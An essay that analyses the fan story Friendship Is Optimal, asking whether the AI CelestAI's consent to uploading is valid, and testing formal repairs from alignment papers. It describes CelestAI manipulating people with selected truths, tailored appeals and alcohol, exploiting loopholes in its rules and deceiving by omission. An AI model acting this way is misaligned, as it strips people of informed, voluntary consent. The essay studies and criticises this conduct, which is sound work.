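# Friendship Is Optimal and consent to uploading obtained by a value-satisfying AI

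## The story and the question it raises

*Friendship Is Optimal* is a 2012 science fiction story by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, set in the fandom of *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*, an animated television series about talking ponies. In the story, a computer scientist builds an artificial intelligence modeled on the series' ruler, Princess Celestia, and gives it the single goal of satisfying human values through friendship and ponies. The AI, which many readers call CelestAI, eventually pursues this goal by copying people's minds into a simulated world, Equestria, where they live on as ponies. It may do this only to people who agree, and almost everyone does.

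Iceman first shared drafts on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI, where readers helped edit them. The story began to appear in instalments on FIMFiction, an archive of pony fan fiction, in mid-November 2012. Iceman wrote it partly to draw attention to AI research and AI safety, according to the page *Friendship is Optimal* on TV Tropes, a fan-edited wiki of storytelling devices. Iceman later let other writers use the setting, and they have written their own stories in it under the name "Optimalverse". In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), a post for the eleventh anniversary, Iceman was still proud of the story but no longer convinced by the picture of AI behind it.

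### What happens

Contributors to TV Tropes describe the plot in scattered entries. Put in order, they give roughly the following.

The story opens in 2011, in a world where AI research is about thirty years ahead of ours. The toy company Hasbro wants an online game for the series' new fans and hires Hofvarpnir Studios, whose chief executive, Hanna, is one of the world's leading AI experts. Her previous game contained an AI called Loki, which showed signs of wanting to take over the world until the studio shut it down. Hanna fears that a badly designed AI will destroy humanity, and she builds CelestAI largely to prevent that. The wiki's contributors see hints that she foresees most of what follows and prefers it to the likely alternatives.

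CelestAI runs every character in the game, *Equestria Online*. David, a lonely young man unlucky in dating, plays it and begins a romance with one of its characters, a shy pony named Butterscotch. Then CelestAI invents uploading, which the characters call emigration. It copies a person's mind into a computer by a process that destroys the body. Lars, who cares about money and status and thinks ponies are for girls, goes along with the business deal to offer uploading because he and the company stand to make a fortune from it.

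Many of the first people to emigrate are terminally ill. Another early emigrant is Rachel, a young girl who runs away from her abusive mother to one of the centres where CelestAI uploads people, and becomes a winged filly named Almond Tart. When David emigrates, CelestAI gives Butterscotch a full mind so that she can be a real companion to him. Hanna emigrates and becomes Princess Luna, Celestia's sister. Lars also emigrates, after complaining that his money buys less and less as other people leave.

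Meanwhile, CelestAI removes its competitors. It shuts down an AI that a depressed programmer created by accident. That AI was about to release a disease that would fix every human face in something like a smile. CelestAI also deletes Hanna's published research from every website it can break into, and persuades the programmers who understand that research to emigrate.

Society outside Equestria breaks down. People with essential but unsatisfying jobs are among those who leave, and nobody replaces them. Suicide bombers attack upload centres in Afghanistan, but this doesn't slow the uploading. A restaurant owner smashes a pony statue with a frying pan, then threatens Lars with the pan. Within a few decades, hardly anyone remains. The last man on Earth refuses to the end. CelestAI cannot persuade him, does not upload him, and waits for him to die.

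Shortly after his death, CelestAI begins to turn the Earth into computing material, along with every animal and plant on it. It does the same to the solar system, the Milky Way and then other galaxies, and is still expanding hundreds of millions of years later. CelestAI cares only about beings that fit the definition of "human" in its design, and it destroys the intelligent species that don't fit. One six-limbed alien species happens to fit, and CelestAI persuades its members to emigrate as well.

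Life in Equestria is very good by most ordinary measures. CelestAI divides it into shards, each made to suit one person or a few people, and chooses the inhabitants to match. David's shard has about twenty mares to every stallion, and Lars's has closer to a hundred. Nobody ages or falls ill, and a pony who "dies" wakes up in hospital after some pain. People can still suffer mentally, though CelestAI tries to reduce this. Very few tire of living, and anyone who gets bored can ask CelestAI to remove the boredom. It lets some people die for good, but only if they ask and it is convinced that death would satisfy their values.

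### Utopia or horror

Readers disagree about whether the story has a happy ending. In *MLP*, a long review of the television series, the essayist Gwern Branwen recalls that readers split about evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a particularly horrifying dystopia, though this is one observer's impression rather than a count. Gwern gives this reaction as typical: "I think MLP:FiO would be hell, but it’s better than our world today." That reader doesn't really belong to either camp, since they think the place is hell but would apparently still choose it over our world.

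By fans' account, Iceman fairly clearly intended the story as cosmic horror, not wish-fulfilment. TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal* lists it under "misaimed fandom" because some people needed this explained to them. At least one early reader expected this kind of trouble. Steven Bukal, commenting on LessWrong, advised Iceman to test the text on pony fans from outside the forum to learn which ideas needed more explaining. But the author's intention can't settle the disagreement, because someone can understand the warning about AI and still think the emigrants ended up rather well off.

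Readers who find the story horrifying do so for different reasons. The poster of *Friendship is Optimal*, a thread on a forum for the science-fiction setting Eldraeverse, treats the story as a perfect example of getting one tiny detail wrong while creating a god. That poster is disturbed that CelestAI creates thinking beings as instruments for satisfying other beings' values, and gives little weight to other commenters' worries about whether an uploaded person is still the same person. TV Tropes contributors focus instead on the people who stayed behind and watched civilisation collapse, and on what happened to the inhabited planets as CelestAI harvested them.

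Some of these objections are easy to accept and don't bear on consent. CelestAI destroyed the aliens without their agreement and gave them nothing in return, so it takes no theory of consent to see that they have a strong complaint. Butterscotch and the other made-to-order ponies raise the harder problem of whether it is acceptable to create a mind for a purpose, but nobody could have asked for their agreement before they existed. The human emigrants are the interesting case for consent because CelestAI asked them, they said yes, and they seem to be thriving.

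### When a yes counts

Valid consent is agreement that makes it permissible to do something to a person that would otherwise wrong them. For example, a surgeon may operate on a patient who agrees to it, but making the same cut without her agreement would be assault. Not every "yes" counts as valid consent. The usual view in medicine, law and philosophy is that consent must meet three conditions to be valid.

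1. Competence. The person must be able, at the time, to understand the decision and reason about it. Young children lack this ability for serious choices, and an adult who normally has it can lose it for an evening by drinking.
2. Information. The person must know what they are agreeing to, in the respects that matter to the choice. A patient doesn't need the chemistry of the anaesthetic, but she does need to know that the surgeon will remove her leg.
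3. Voluntariness. The choice must be the person's own, and not the result of coercion or manipulation. Coercion, in its plainest form, means getting someone to choose an option by threatening to make the alternatives worse. Manipulation is influence that is neither force nor honest persuasion, and philosophers disagree about exactly where it begins.

These can fail separately. A sober, well-informed man can sign a contract at gunpoint, and a woman under no pressure can agree to something she has completely misunderstood.

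None of the conditions has to be met perfectly. Nobody is ever fully informed or free of all influence, so requiring that would make consent impossible. People usually require more for consent when the stakes are higher. A nod is enough for a haircut, but an irreversible operation requires much more. Emigration destroys the body and moves the person permanently into a world that CelestAI controls, so the standard for consenting to it must be among the strictest.

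Rachel's case is probably the clearest failure of consent in the story. She is a young child fleeing her mother, and she cannot weigh an irreversible change of species. CelestAI may still have been right to take her in, given where she came from, but the justification would then be her safety, and her "yes" would add very little to it. The adults' cases are harder to judge. CelestAI persuades David through his loneliness and Lars with the help of a strong drink, and other emigrants were dying or living in a society that had stopped functioning. Any of the three conditions might be in doubt, and which one may differ from person to person. The information condition is also hard to apply because people disagree about whether a person survives uploading at all, and it isn't obvious what CelestAI would have to tell someone about that.

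CelestAI's own rule requires much less than any of this, only that a person say or write that they agree. So "everyone consented" is true in the story if it means that every emigrant said or wrote this, but it is doubtful at best if it means that every emigrant gave valid consent, and for Rachel it looks false.

### Harm and wrong

If some of the consents were invalid, a defender of CelestAI could still point out how well everyone is doing. Whether that defense works depends on the distinction between harming people and wronging them.

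Harming someone, in the ordinary sense, means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, while wronging them means violating what you owe them. The two often go together, as when a thief takes a pensioner's savings, but either can happen without the other. A baker who makes better bread than the shop across the street may ruin its owner, which harms him but doesn't wrong him, because he had no right to keep his customers. A neighbour who lets himself into your house while you are at work, sleeps on your sofa and leaves no trace has wronged you without harming you. A person can even be better off for being wronged. A doctor who secretly gives a blood transfusion to a competent adult who has refused one may save her life, but she still has a serious grievance.

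It is hard to argue that CelestAI harmed the emigrants, because harm depends largely on what would have happened to them otherwise. The terminally ill would have died within months. People who left late would have stayed in a collapsing society, although CelestAI did much to cause the collapse. The smile-disease AI suggests that humanity might not have survived long without CelestAI. Iceman set up the story in CelestAI's favour, which makes it more useful as a thought experiment. If the emigrants still have a complaint, it is more likely to be that CelestAI wronged them, which could be true even if they ended up better off.

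### The puzzle and its two parts

Many readers seem drawn to all three of these claims:

1. Every emigrant agreed, in speech or in writing.
2. Every emigrant's values are now satisfied about as fully as CelestAI can manage.
3. CelestAI nevertheless did something to them that it should not have done.

Readers who see a utopia can simply drop the third. Readers who want to keep it owe some account of what the wrong was, and the second claim makes this harder than it first appears. The standard complaint about contented people in dystopias is that they merely feel content, because of a drug or a comforting lie. But Hanna did not build CelestAI to produce a feeling. Value satisfaction means the degree to which the world is as a person's own values would have it. A father who values his daughter's safety does not get what he values by believing, falsely, that she is safe. If the second claim is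 true in that demanding sense, the emigrants have what they care about, and an objector can't just say that they have been fooled into good cheer. (Whether it is true in that sense is another matter, especially once CelestAI starts editing minds.)

The unease behind the third claim could be about how people got to Equestria or about their condition once they are there. The first concern is whether their agreement was worth anything, given what CelestAI told them, offered them and did to the world around them. The second is that CelestAI designs their surroundings, supplies their friends and decides which requests to grant. It also goes on consuming galaxies, and according to TV Tropes, nobody inside is ever likely to find out or be able to stop it. This is an extreme case of comfortable disempowerment, in which people live well but no longer control their collective future.

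The objection to life in Equestria and the objection to how people get there are easy to confuse because they always arise together in the story, but altered versions of the story separate them. Imagine a woman who spends ten unhurried years studying CelestAI's design, with her friends still around her and civilisation in good order, and then decides to emigrate. Anyone who still objects must be objecting to life in Equestria itself. Now imagine that CelestAI tells a man that the upload chair is a dental chair, and he wakes up in a simulated country that he loves, whose citizens govern themselves and can leave whenever they like. Here the objection can only be to how he got there.

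The first complaint can't apply to everyone in the story. Ponies in Equestria can have children, and those children never emigrated, so nobody deceived or pressured them into it. If something is wrong with their situation, it must be something about the life CelestAI has given them.

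## How an optimiser treats a rule that requires consent

The consent rule never applied to the children born in Equestria. For people outside, the rule was the main protection from being uploaded against their will, so it matters exactly what Hanna required of CelestAI.

### The goal and its restrictions

Three restrictions limit how CelestAI may deal with people while it satisfies their values through friendship and ponies.

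CelestAI must have a person's spoken or written agreement before it uploads them or alters their mind. According to TV Tropes, the right words count as agreement however little the person understands them and whatever state they are in. For alterations to the mind, the wiki adds that the person must also want the change "at their fundamental level", though CelestAI judges whether they do. Uploading itself includes some alterations, and a single agreement to upload seems to cover them all. New arrivals can immediately move a pony's body, know how ponies greet each other and find ponies attractive.

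The second restriction forbids coercion, but only as CelestAI's program defines the word. That definition doesn't include arranging events so that a person ends up agreeing, as CelestAI tells Lars when he objects that this amounts to coercion.

The third restriction, on honesty, protects only employees of Hofvarpnir Studios. CelestAI may tell them only what it believes to be true. It rarely lies outright to anyone else either, but according to TV Tropes this is because people might stop trusting it if it did. It relies instead on omissions and very exact wording.

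None of these restrictions covers what CelestAI must do after someone says no. It may ask again the next day, or wait until the person is lonelier.

### Meeting a condition at the lowest cost

A maximiser is a system that calculates how much of some quantity to expect from each of its options, then picks the option with the highest expected amount. An invented example shows how such a system treats a consent rule.

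Suppose CelestAI wants to upload Miriam, a schoolteacher who has never played the game. By its measure of value satisfaction, her life will be worth 100 if she uploads and 40 if she doesn't. CelestAI can approach her in three ways. It can tell her everything relevant to the decision, including the reasons against uploading. It can tell her only true things, but select the ones most likely to persuade her. Or it can select truths in this way and also get her drunk. If she says yes with probability p, the expected value is 100p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 60p.

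| Method | Chance of a yes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain disclosure | 30% | 58 |
| Selected truths | 70% | 82 |
| Selected truths and alcohol | 95% | 97 |

All three methods comply with the rule, and CelestAI picks the third. Without the rule, it would upload Miriam at once and get the full 100, which is 3 points more than it gets with the third method. CelestAI doesn't have to be indifferent to Miriam to act this way. The 100 and the 40 measure how well her life goes by her own values, so CelestAI gets her drunk for the sake of those values.

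Like CelestAI, a surgeon who believes that an operation would do Miriam good hopes for a yes and may argue for one. But if Miriam understands the operation and refuses, the surgeon has a reason to stop, because the decision belongs to her. Getting her drunk would be pointless to such a surgeon, since a drunken yes wouldn't give permission. CelestAI has no such reason to stop. After a refusal it can still gain the 60 points, and it can use the refusal mostly as evidence about which method to try next.

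I think meeting a condition with as little effort as possible is harmless when the condition is a good one. A builder who spends as little as he can on complying with the fire code still puts up a safe building if the code is sound. The trouble therefore lies in the gap between what the rule requires (certain words) and what it is supposed to protect (valid consent). That gap matters more as the optimiser gets better, since a clumsy AI that could think only of plain disclosure would follow the same rule and look perfectly respectful.

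The example also assumes a system that actually maximises a number. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*, Iceman denies that AlphaGo or GPT has a utility function in that sense, so the arithmetic applies to CelestAI but may not apply to other AIs.

### Restricting the method

The Eldraeverse poster wanted, among other things, "rather tighter consent rules". The simplest way to tighten them is to penalise or ban bad methods of obtaining consent.

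Suppose Hanna subtracts a penalty whenever CelestAI uses a method other than plain disclosure. Disclosure scores 58 and selected truths score 82, so the penalty on selected truths must exceed 24 for disclosure to score higher. The penalty on the third method must exceed 39. A single penalty of 30 on both would lower selected truths to 52, below disclosure, but leave the third method at 67, so CelestAI would still get Miriam drunk.

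The required penalty also grows with the stakes. If CelestAI values Miriam's uploaded life at 1,000 because it will last so long, disclosure is worth 328, selected truths 712 and the third method 952. For CelestAI to prefer disclosure, the penalties must now exceed 384 for selected truths and 624 for the third method. Lives in Equestria can last hundreds of millions of years, so almost any fixed penalty would eventually be too small.

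CelestAI's goal already contains a penalty for dishonest treatment, because most people value honest treatment and CelestAI is supposed to satisfy their values. But CelestAI can trade that value against the others. With the original numbers, it would tell Miriam selected truths unless her dislike of them outweighed four-tenths of what she stands to gain by emigrating.

A ban works like an infinite penalty, so CelestAI won't use a banned method however much is at stake. If Hanna bans alcohol, CelestAI uses selected truths instead. Extending the honesty rule from employees to everyone wouldn't prevent this, because selected truths are all true. If she bans selected truths as well, CelestAI looks for any method she didn't ban that works more than 30% of the time, such as giving Miriam a pony friend who will miss her if she stays behind.

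Even a complete list of banned methods doesn't limit how often CelestAI may ask. Suppose it may use only plain disclosure, and each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success. Nine attempts would then produce a yes about 96% of the time, slightly above the success rate with alcohol. People who refuse once are more likely to refuse again, so the true figure would be lower, but CelestAI can also choose when to ask. A ban on methods therefore also needs a rule that makes a refusal final, or at least hard to reopen.

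### Removing the incentive to influence the person

Another approach is to keep the list of methods unchanged and try to ensure that CelestAI gains nothing by changing Miriam's mind. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) worked out a general version of this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of an AI's environment "delicate" if it is hard to say what the AI should want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs, and Miriam's willingness to emigrate would also qualify.

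The method starts with a diagram of causes and effects. An AI has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from the AI's action, through that thing, to the AI's reward. In Miriam's case, the chain runs from what CelestAI does, through her willingness, to the upload and its 100 points. Farquhar and colleagues cut the chain by changing how the AI scores its actions. The AI calculates the reward as if the delicate part, here Miriam's willingness, had developed as it would have under some default action.

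They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it expects to gain nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

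In Miriam's case, with plain disclosure as the default, CelestAI must score every method as if her chance of agreeing were 30%, so all three methods score 58. This is an improvement because CelestAI no longer gains anything by getting her drunk, but it has no reason to avoid doing so either. If disclosure takes a whole afternoon and that lowers its score by 1 point, getting her drunk scores higher, 58 to 57. A penalty of 2 on the other methods would now be enough to prevent this, whereas the earlier version needed a penalty of about 40. The smaller penalty would also remain enough however valuable life in Equestria became. The two repairs therefore work much better together than either does alone.

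The result depends heavily on the choice of default. If the default is never to contact Miriam, she never agrees, every method scores 40, and CelestAI has no reason to tell her that uploading exists. If the default is the kind of advertising companies already use, CelestAI counts on whatever agreement that advertising would have produced. Someone has to decide which default treats her fairly, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

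If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the ice-cream agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to its circumstances without having engineered them. But a CelestAI built this way would accept a yes from a woman who walked into the upload centre already drunk, because removing its incentive to spoil people's consent doesn't enable it to detect when their consent is already spoiled.

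The authors tested the method in a simulated content recommender, where a system earned a reward for each click and users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift but didn't stop it, and didn't meaningfully reduce the system's accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The authors conclude that their method provides safety only where the delicate part is "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Miriam's willingness probably isn't stable in this sense once her friends start emigrating for reasons of their own.

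### Judging by uninfluenced preferences

CelestAI's influence could change Miriam's preferences as well as her answer, in which case the figures of 100 and 40 would depend on which preferences were used to calculate them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a model in which how a person evaluates outcomes can change over time, partly because of what the AI does.

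In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him one anyway, he rates that as −100, but he becomes a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100. An AI that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him whenever it has at least three steps, because his later ratings then outweigh the first.

A natural fix is to judge everything by the preferences the person would have had without the AI. Suppose that of a hundred people in Miriam's position, thirty would agree after plain disclosure and rate uploaded life at 100. The other seventy would refuse and, by their uninfluenced preferences, rate uploaded life at 20 and staying at 40. Plain disclosure still averages 58. Telling people only selected truths brings in forty who would rather have stayed, and the average falls to 50. Adding alcohol raises that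 number to sixty-five, and the average falls to 45. CelestAI now chooses plain disclosure even without a penalty.

This result depends on the 20. If the seventy are mistaken, and uploaded life would serve their own uninfluenced values well, the original figures of 58, 82 and 97 come back, and so does the alcohol. CelestAI would presumably say that most refusals are of this kind. Carroll and colleagues could partly avoid the problem, because their model counts a person's beliefs and emotions as part of how they evaluate things, so a refusal based on a mistake would still lower the score. But CelestAI's goal refers to people's values, and a person can be wrong about what would satisfy those. Judging by uninfluenced preferences protects people from having their values changed for the AI's convenience, but it doesn't give them the right to make their own mistakes, which is a large part of what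 consent is for.

"Uninfluenced" is also hard to define once CelestAI has changed the whole world. Knowing what Miriam would have wanted without CelestAI requires describing a world in which it never existed, and in that world the smile-disease AI might have killed her. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard in practice to say what would have happened if an AI had done nothing.

They compare eight objectives and find that each either permits influence that people may not want or makes the AI too cautious to be much use. One of the cautious objectives requires the AI to let the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. Beliefs count too, so even plain disclosure would break this requirement, and CelestAI couldn't inform Miriam well enough for her to consent. Another allows an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences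 the person could come to have. This rule would allow a more persuasive AI to do less, because the AI could lead the person to a wider range of preferences. For CelestAI, that range might include nearly any preferences, including some by which emigration is worse than doing nothing.

That seems a reasonable drawback for an AI offering something irreversible. It would also mean that the terminally ill people who wanted to emigrate, and understood the choice, would die instead. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to say which kinds of influence are legitimate, which the formal proposals were partly meant to avoid.

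### Who gets asked

All these repairs concern people whom CelestAI already has to ask. The consent rule has a second gap, in the definition of "human".

TV Tropes contributors infer that CelestAI counts a species as human if its brain is similar enough in structure to ours. The six-limbed aliens pass this test, although CelestAI says most people wouldn't call them human. Other intelligent species that had civilisations of their own don't pass. According to the wiki, Iceman has said that CelestAI also values the ponies it creates as much as humans.

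The lives of a species outside the definition of human count for 0. If the matter of their planet would add 5 points to life in Equestria, taking the planet scores 5 and leaving it alone scores 0. CelestAI has no reason to ask for their consent, so the chance of a yes isn't part of the calculation. Even if Hanna had written a perfect consent rule for humans, these species would still have died.

Path-specific objectives wouldn't have saved the aliens either, because CelestAI takes their planet for its matter and can do so without influencing anyone's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish their approach from methods that discourage an AI from changing parts of its environment for any reason. A restriction of the second kind would have helped the aliens more, but it would also have hindered much of what Hanna wanted CelestAI to do.

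Widening the definition of "human" to include every thinking being would help a great deal, because CelestAI would then have to count those beings' values and ask before uploading them. But it would seek their consent with the same methods of persuasion it uses on everyone else.

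## Persuasion, manipulation and deception

David and Lars both agree to upload, which satisfies the consent rule, but CelestAI gets David's agreement mostly by talking to him and Lars's with the help of alcohol. Whether either agreement is valid consent depends partly on what separates honest persuasion from manipulation and deception.

### Two agreements

CelestAI gives the lonely David an explanation of his failures at dating and offers him a life with Butterscotch. He accepts.

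By then CelestAI knows David well. TV Tropes lists its complete knowledge of a person's mind among the consequences of uploading, so before David emigrates it presumably has to work from what he says and does. It can still learn a lot about him this way, because it runs every character he meets in the game. Until he emigrates, even the pony he is courting is more or less CelestAI playing a part.

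Lars, who backed uploading only as a business, is much less willing. He ends up at an upload centre, apparently gets drunk there, and agrees to be uploaded.

CelestAI has four means of influence in these cases, and they threaten different conditions of valid consent. One is to choose which truths to tell, as it could with Miriam. It might also explain to David why his relationships failed without adding that many people with the same record later marry happily. Everything it told him could be true and still leave him with a one-sided picture, so it is doubtful that his consent would be informed.

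CelestAI can also frame a fact in whatever way is most likely to get the reaction it wants. "You will never be alone again" and "CelestAI will choose your neighbours" could describe the same move to Equestria. If David would agree to upload after hearing one sentence but not the other, his answer depends more on the wording than on the facts. This may make his consent less voluntary as well as less informed.

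A tailored appeal targets what a particular person wants most. Butterscotch is such an appeal to David. For Lars, who complains that his money buys less and less, the obvious appeal is a place where he would lack for nothing. Tailoring can't be wrong in itself, since a thoughtful birthday present is also a tailored appeal, but it threatens voluntariness if the person can hardly resist the offer.

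Only Lars's case involves intoxication, which threatens competence.

### Alcohol and competence

Competence depends on the decision. A man who has had four whiskies can competently choose a sandwich or refuse a dance, but he probably can't weigh the permanent loss of his body. To decide competently about emigrating, Lars has to be able to keep in mind the reasons against it, including the ones that made him hostile that morning, and compare them with what CelestAI is offering. It isn't enough for him to know roughly where he is and what he is saying.

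A defender of CelestAI might answer that nobody forced Lars to drink, but that matters much more to his responsibility for what he does while drunk than to whether his consent is valid. If he drinks and then drives into a garden wall, he has to pay for a new one. If he signs a form that evening giving away a kidney, no decent surgeon will operate on the basis of it. Holding him responsible for the wall protects other people from what he does when drunk, while the consent requirement protects him from what other people might do to him.

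CelestAI, like the surgeon, could wait until morning. If it expected Lars to agree once sober, it would lose almost nothing by asking him then. The obvious reason to accept his drunken consent at once is that he would be less likely to consent sober, which suggests that the alcohol influenced his decision.

How drunk Lars was matters. If a single drink merely relaxed him enough to listen to an argument he had refused to hear, his consent would be harder to dismiss, because hostility can distort judgement too and he might have thought more clearly slightly relaxed than angry. But emigration is irreversible, so anyone unsure whether he is competent has good reason not to rely on his answer yet.

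Lars's consent is therefore probably invalid whether or not CelestAI manipulated him. David was apparently sober, and competent adults often make large decisions while lonely. If his consent is flawed, the flaw must be in how CelestAI persuaded him.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), they agree far less about which influences are manipulative. Three accounts of manipulation give different results for David and Lars.

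Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their definition explains why people feel like puppets when they discover that someone has manipulated them.

David knows that CelestAI wants him to emigrate, but he can't easily see how it influences him. He doesn't know which explanations of his failures it considered and dropped, or how many of Butterscotch's endearing habits it chose after seeing what kept him in the game longer. On this account, CelestAI probably manipulates him.

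Surprisingly, Lars, who got drunk, perhaps doesn't count as manipulated, while the man who was talked into emigrating does. Lars knows he is drinking and what alcohol does, and he can guess why CelestAI, which aims to upload him, might keep serving him. Very little is hidden from him unless CelestAI disguised the strength of the drink.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, rejects the hidden-influence account because of cases like this, where the manipulation is open. In one of his examples, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until guilt makes her cancel the trip. In another, a worker openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that she will lose a promotion.

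Supporters of the account can reply that openly tempting someone isn't manipulation. If the person can't resist, it is coercion, and if she can resist but doesn't, she has merely acted on a bad reason. That reply has some force against the guilt trip, but it doesn't fit Lars's case. Alcohol mainly weakens his ability to judge incentives, and it can do so even when he watches the barman pour it.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation must stay hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride stops being a manipulator the moment the buyer notices, even though the salesman is still doing the same thing. The definition also encourages the idea that people should protect themselves by being more alert, but David could be extremely alert and still be no match for CelestAI.

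**Faulty attitudes.** In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) argues that to manipulate a person is to try to make his beliefs, desires, emotions or attention fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if the person dwells on something that matters little to the choice he faces.

Noggle's account covers influence that works on a person from the inside, which he compares to riding a horse. He treats changes to someone's circumstances separately and compares them to herding cattle. Part of what CelestAI does to David is closer to herding, since a life with Butterscotch is a real option that he didn't have before. The explanation of his failures, however, works from the inside. Even if it is entirely true, hearing it just before he decides may focus his attention on his worst evenings and make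 him more hopeless about dating than the facts warrant.

For Noggle, whether David's attitudes are faulty depends on the influencer's own standards. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, treats Noggle's theory as the most significant one that defines manipulation from the influencer's side. The theory makes sense for a con man who sells a bridge he knows isn't for sale. But CelestAI thinks David should want to emigrate, so by its standards his enthusiasm is correct, and perhaps his gloom about staying is too. On this account, CelestAI manipulates him only if it believes it is making him gloomier than he ought to be.

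Some philosophers instead use objective standards, asking whether the attitudes really are faulty. The verdict on David then depends heavily on whether his prospects outside were as bad as he came to think and whether Equestria is as good for him as CelestAI claims. This is awkward for a theory of consent, because people want consent to settle whether CelestAI may upload David even when others disagree about whether the move is good for him.

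Lars's case is easier to judge, because drunken confidence about an irreversible choice is faulty by nearly anyone's standards. He may instead have kept his low opinion of Equestria and given in. Noggle later extended his theory to cover this possibility, so that getting someone to act against his own better judgement also counts as manipulation. Massimo Renzo, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, adds that someone can manipulate you into doing what you have good reason to do by getting you to do it for the wrong reason. So even if Equestria is the best place for Lars, CelestAI could still have manipulated him into going.

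**Indifference to revealing reasons.** Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who wants another person to do, think or feel something, and who chooses a method of getting them there without caring whether it reveals to that person any reasons they may have for doing so. The test is whether the manipulator would have used the method even if it revealed no reasons.

Klenk originally called this carelessness, but he dropped the word in *Rethinking Manipulation* because it suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many of them scheme with great care. CelestAI schemes about as carefully as anyone could imagine, but it fits the definition very well.

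Lars's case is straightforward because alcohol doesn't reveal any reason to live in Equestria. The explanation CelestAI gives David may well reveal good reasons. But CelestAI picks that explanation because it expects it to work, and would have played him a meaningless tune instead if that had worked better.

Klenk's definition allows CelestAI to count as indifferent even though it probably cares about David's values more than most of his friends do. His example is parents who care whether their small child has reasons to do something, but who pick whatever method gets it done because the child doesn't yet grasp reasons. CelestAI treats David roughly this way, although David is an adult. Klenk suspects that what the parents do is often permissible. On his definition, then, an influence can be manipulative without being wrong, and more argument is needed before manipulation counts against David's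 consent.

### Manipulating with true statements

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, uses invented cases to argue that people can manipulate others even while sticking to the truth and offering good reasons.

In one example, a ninety-year-old patient insists on an expensive treatment that her doctor doesn't want to give her, because she is unlikely to live long enough to benefit from it and someone else could use it. Instead of telling her that 90 per cent of patients survive the treatment, he tells her that 10 per cent don't, which is equally true. She decides that it is too risky, and they remain on good terms. CelestAI's restrictions would allow everything the doctor says.

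The patient makes a kind of mistake by reacting to the wording, but nobody makes a similar mistake in another of Gorin's cases. Jacques believes that if God didn't exist, his life would be pointless and he would have no reason to continue it. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques reflects calmly, accepts them and kills himself. James still looks like a manipulator, even though he gave Jacques serious arguments and left him to think.

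One could object that Jacques had already gone wrong by believing that life without God is pointless. So Gorin adds a case in which even the conclusion is right. A politician cares only about global warming but knows she can't win on it. She adopts whichever other policies are most popular and argues for them persuasively. Gorin lets us suppose that those policies are also correct. Her voters then vote for her for good reasons, yet she seems to have manipulated them, because she would have argued for any policy that got her elected.

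David could be in the same position as those voters. His explanation may be true, the companionship real and the decision sensible. If Gorin is right, none of this rules out manipulation. Gorin doesn't claim that manipulation is always wrong, though, so the argument mainly removes the defence that everything CelestAI said was true.

A related defence is that CelestAI can't avoid influencing David, because it must mention either the advantages or the drawbacks first. Defenders of nudges, small non-coercive changes to how people meet a choice, make the same point about how surgeons present survival rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia has a good reply. Passengers on a packed subway train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, some influence from wording and order is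 unavoidable, but CelestAI still needs some justification for choosing them to get David to agree.

### What CelestAI leaves out

The philosopher Tom Dougherty holds that deceiving someone about a deal-breaker voids their consent. A deal-breaker is a feature that would have made the person refuse the arrangement had they known about it. The view is intuitively appealing. If a woman lets a lodger have her spare room on the condition that he has no dog, and he lies about having one, she hasn't agreed to let him live there with the dog.

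The view that lying about a deal-breaker voids consent faces at least three objections. One is that people can have trivial deal-breakers. Suppose a customer would never let a supporter of a particular football club into her house, and her decorator supports that club but lies about it. If the lie voids her consent, he is trespassing the whole time he paints her ceiling. A defender can accept this and add that some trespasses are less serious than others, but many people will find the conclusion hard to believe.

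The view can also be too lenient. Suppose David is so lonely that he would agree to emigrate whatever he learned about Equestria. He then has no deal-breakers, so on this view CelestAI could lie to him about everything without affecting his consent. In general, the more desperate people are, the fewer deal-breakers they have. A rule that lets others deceive desperate people more freely is flawed, so deception about a deal-breaker can't be the only kind that matters.

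And the view concerns deception, while CelestAI mostly leaves things out. An omission becomes deceptive when the speaker foresees a false assumption and relies on it. A man selling his house needn't tell buyers that he was unhappy there. But if he knows that a buyer wrongly assumes the cellar stays dry, and shows her round only in August so that she keeps thinking so, he is misleading her without saying anything false.

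CelestAI might not be telling David everything about Butterscotch or about how Equestria will grow. If he believes that Butterscotch already loves him and is waiting, he is wrong about his main reason for going, since she doesn't yet have a full mind. He may understand this, having played a game whose characters an AI runs, but he might still not realise that CelestAI will then give her a mind suited to him. He could object to that for her sake. Equestria will also grow by consuming inhabited planets, which many decent people would refuse to take part in.

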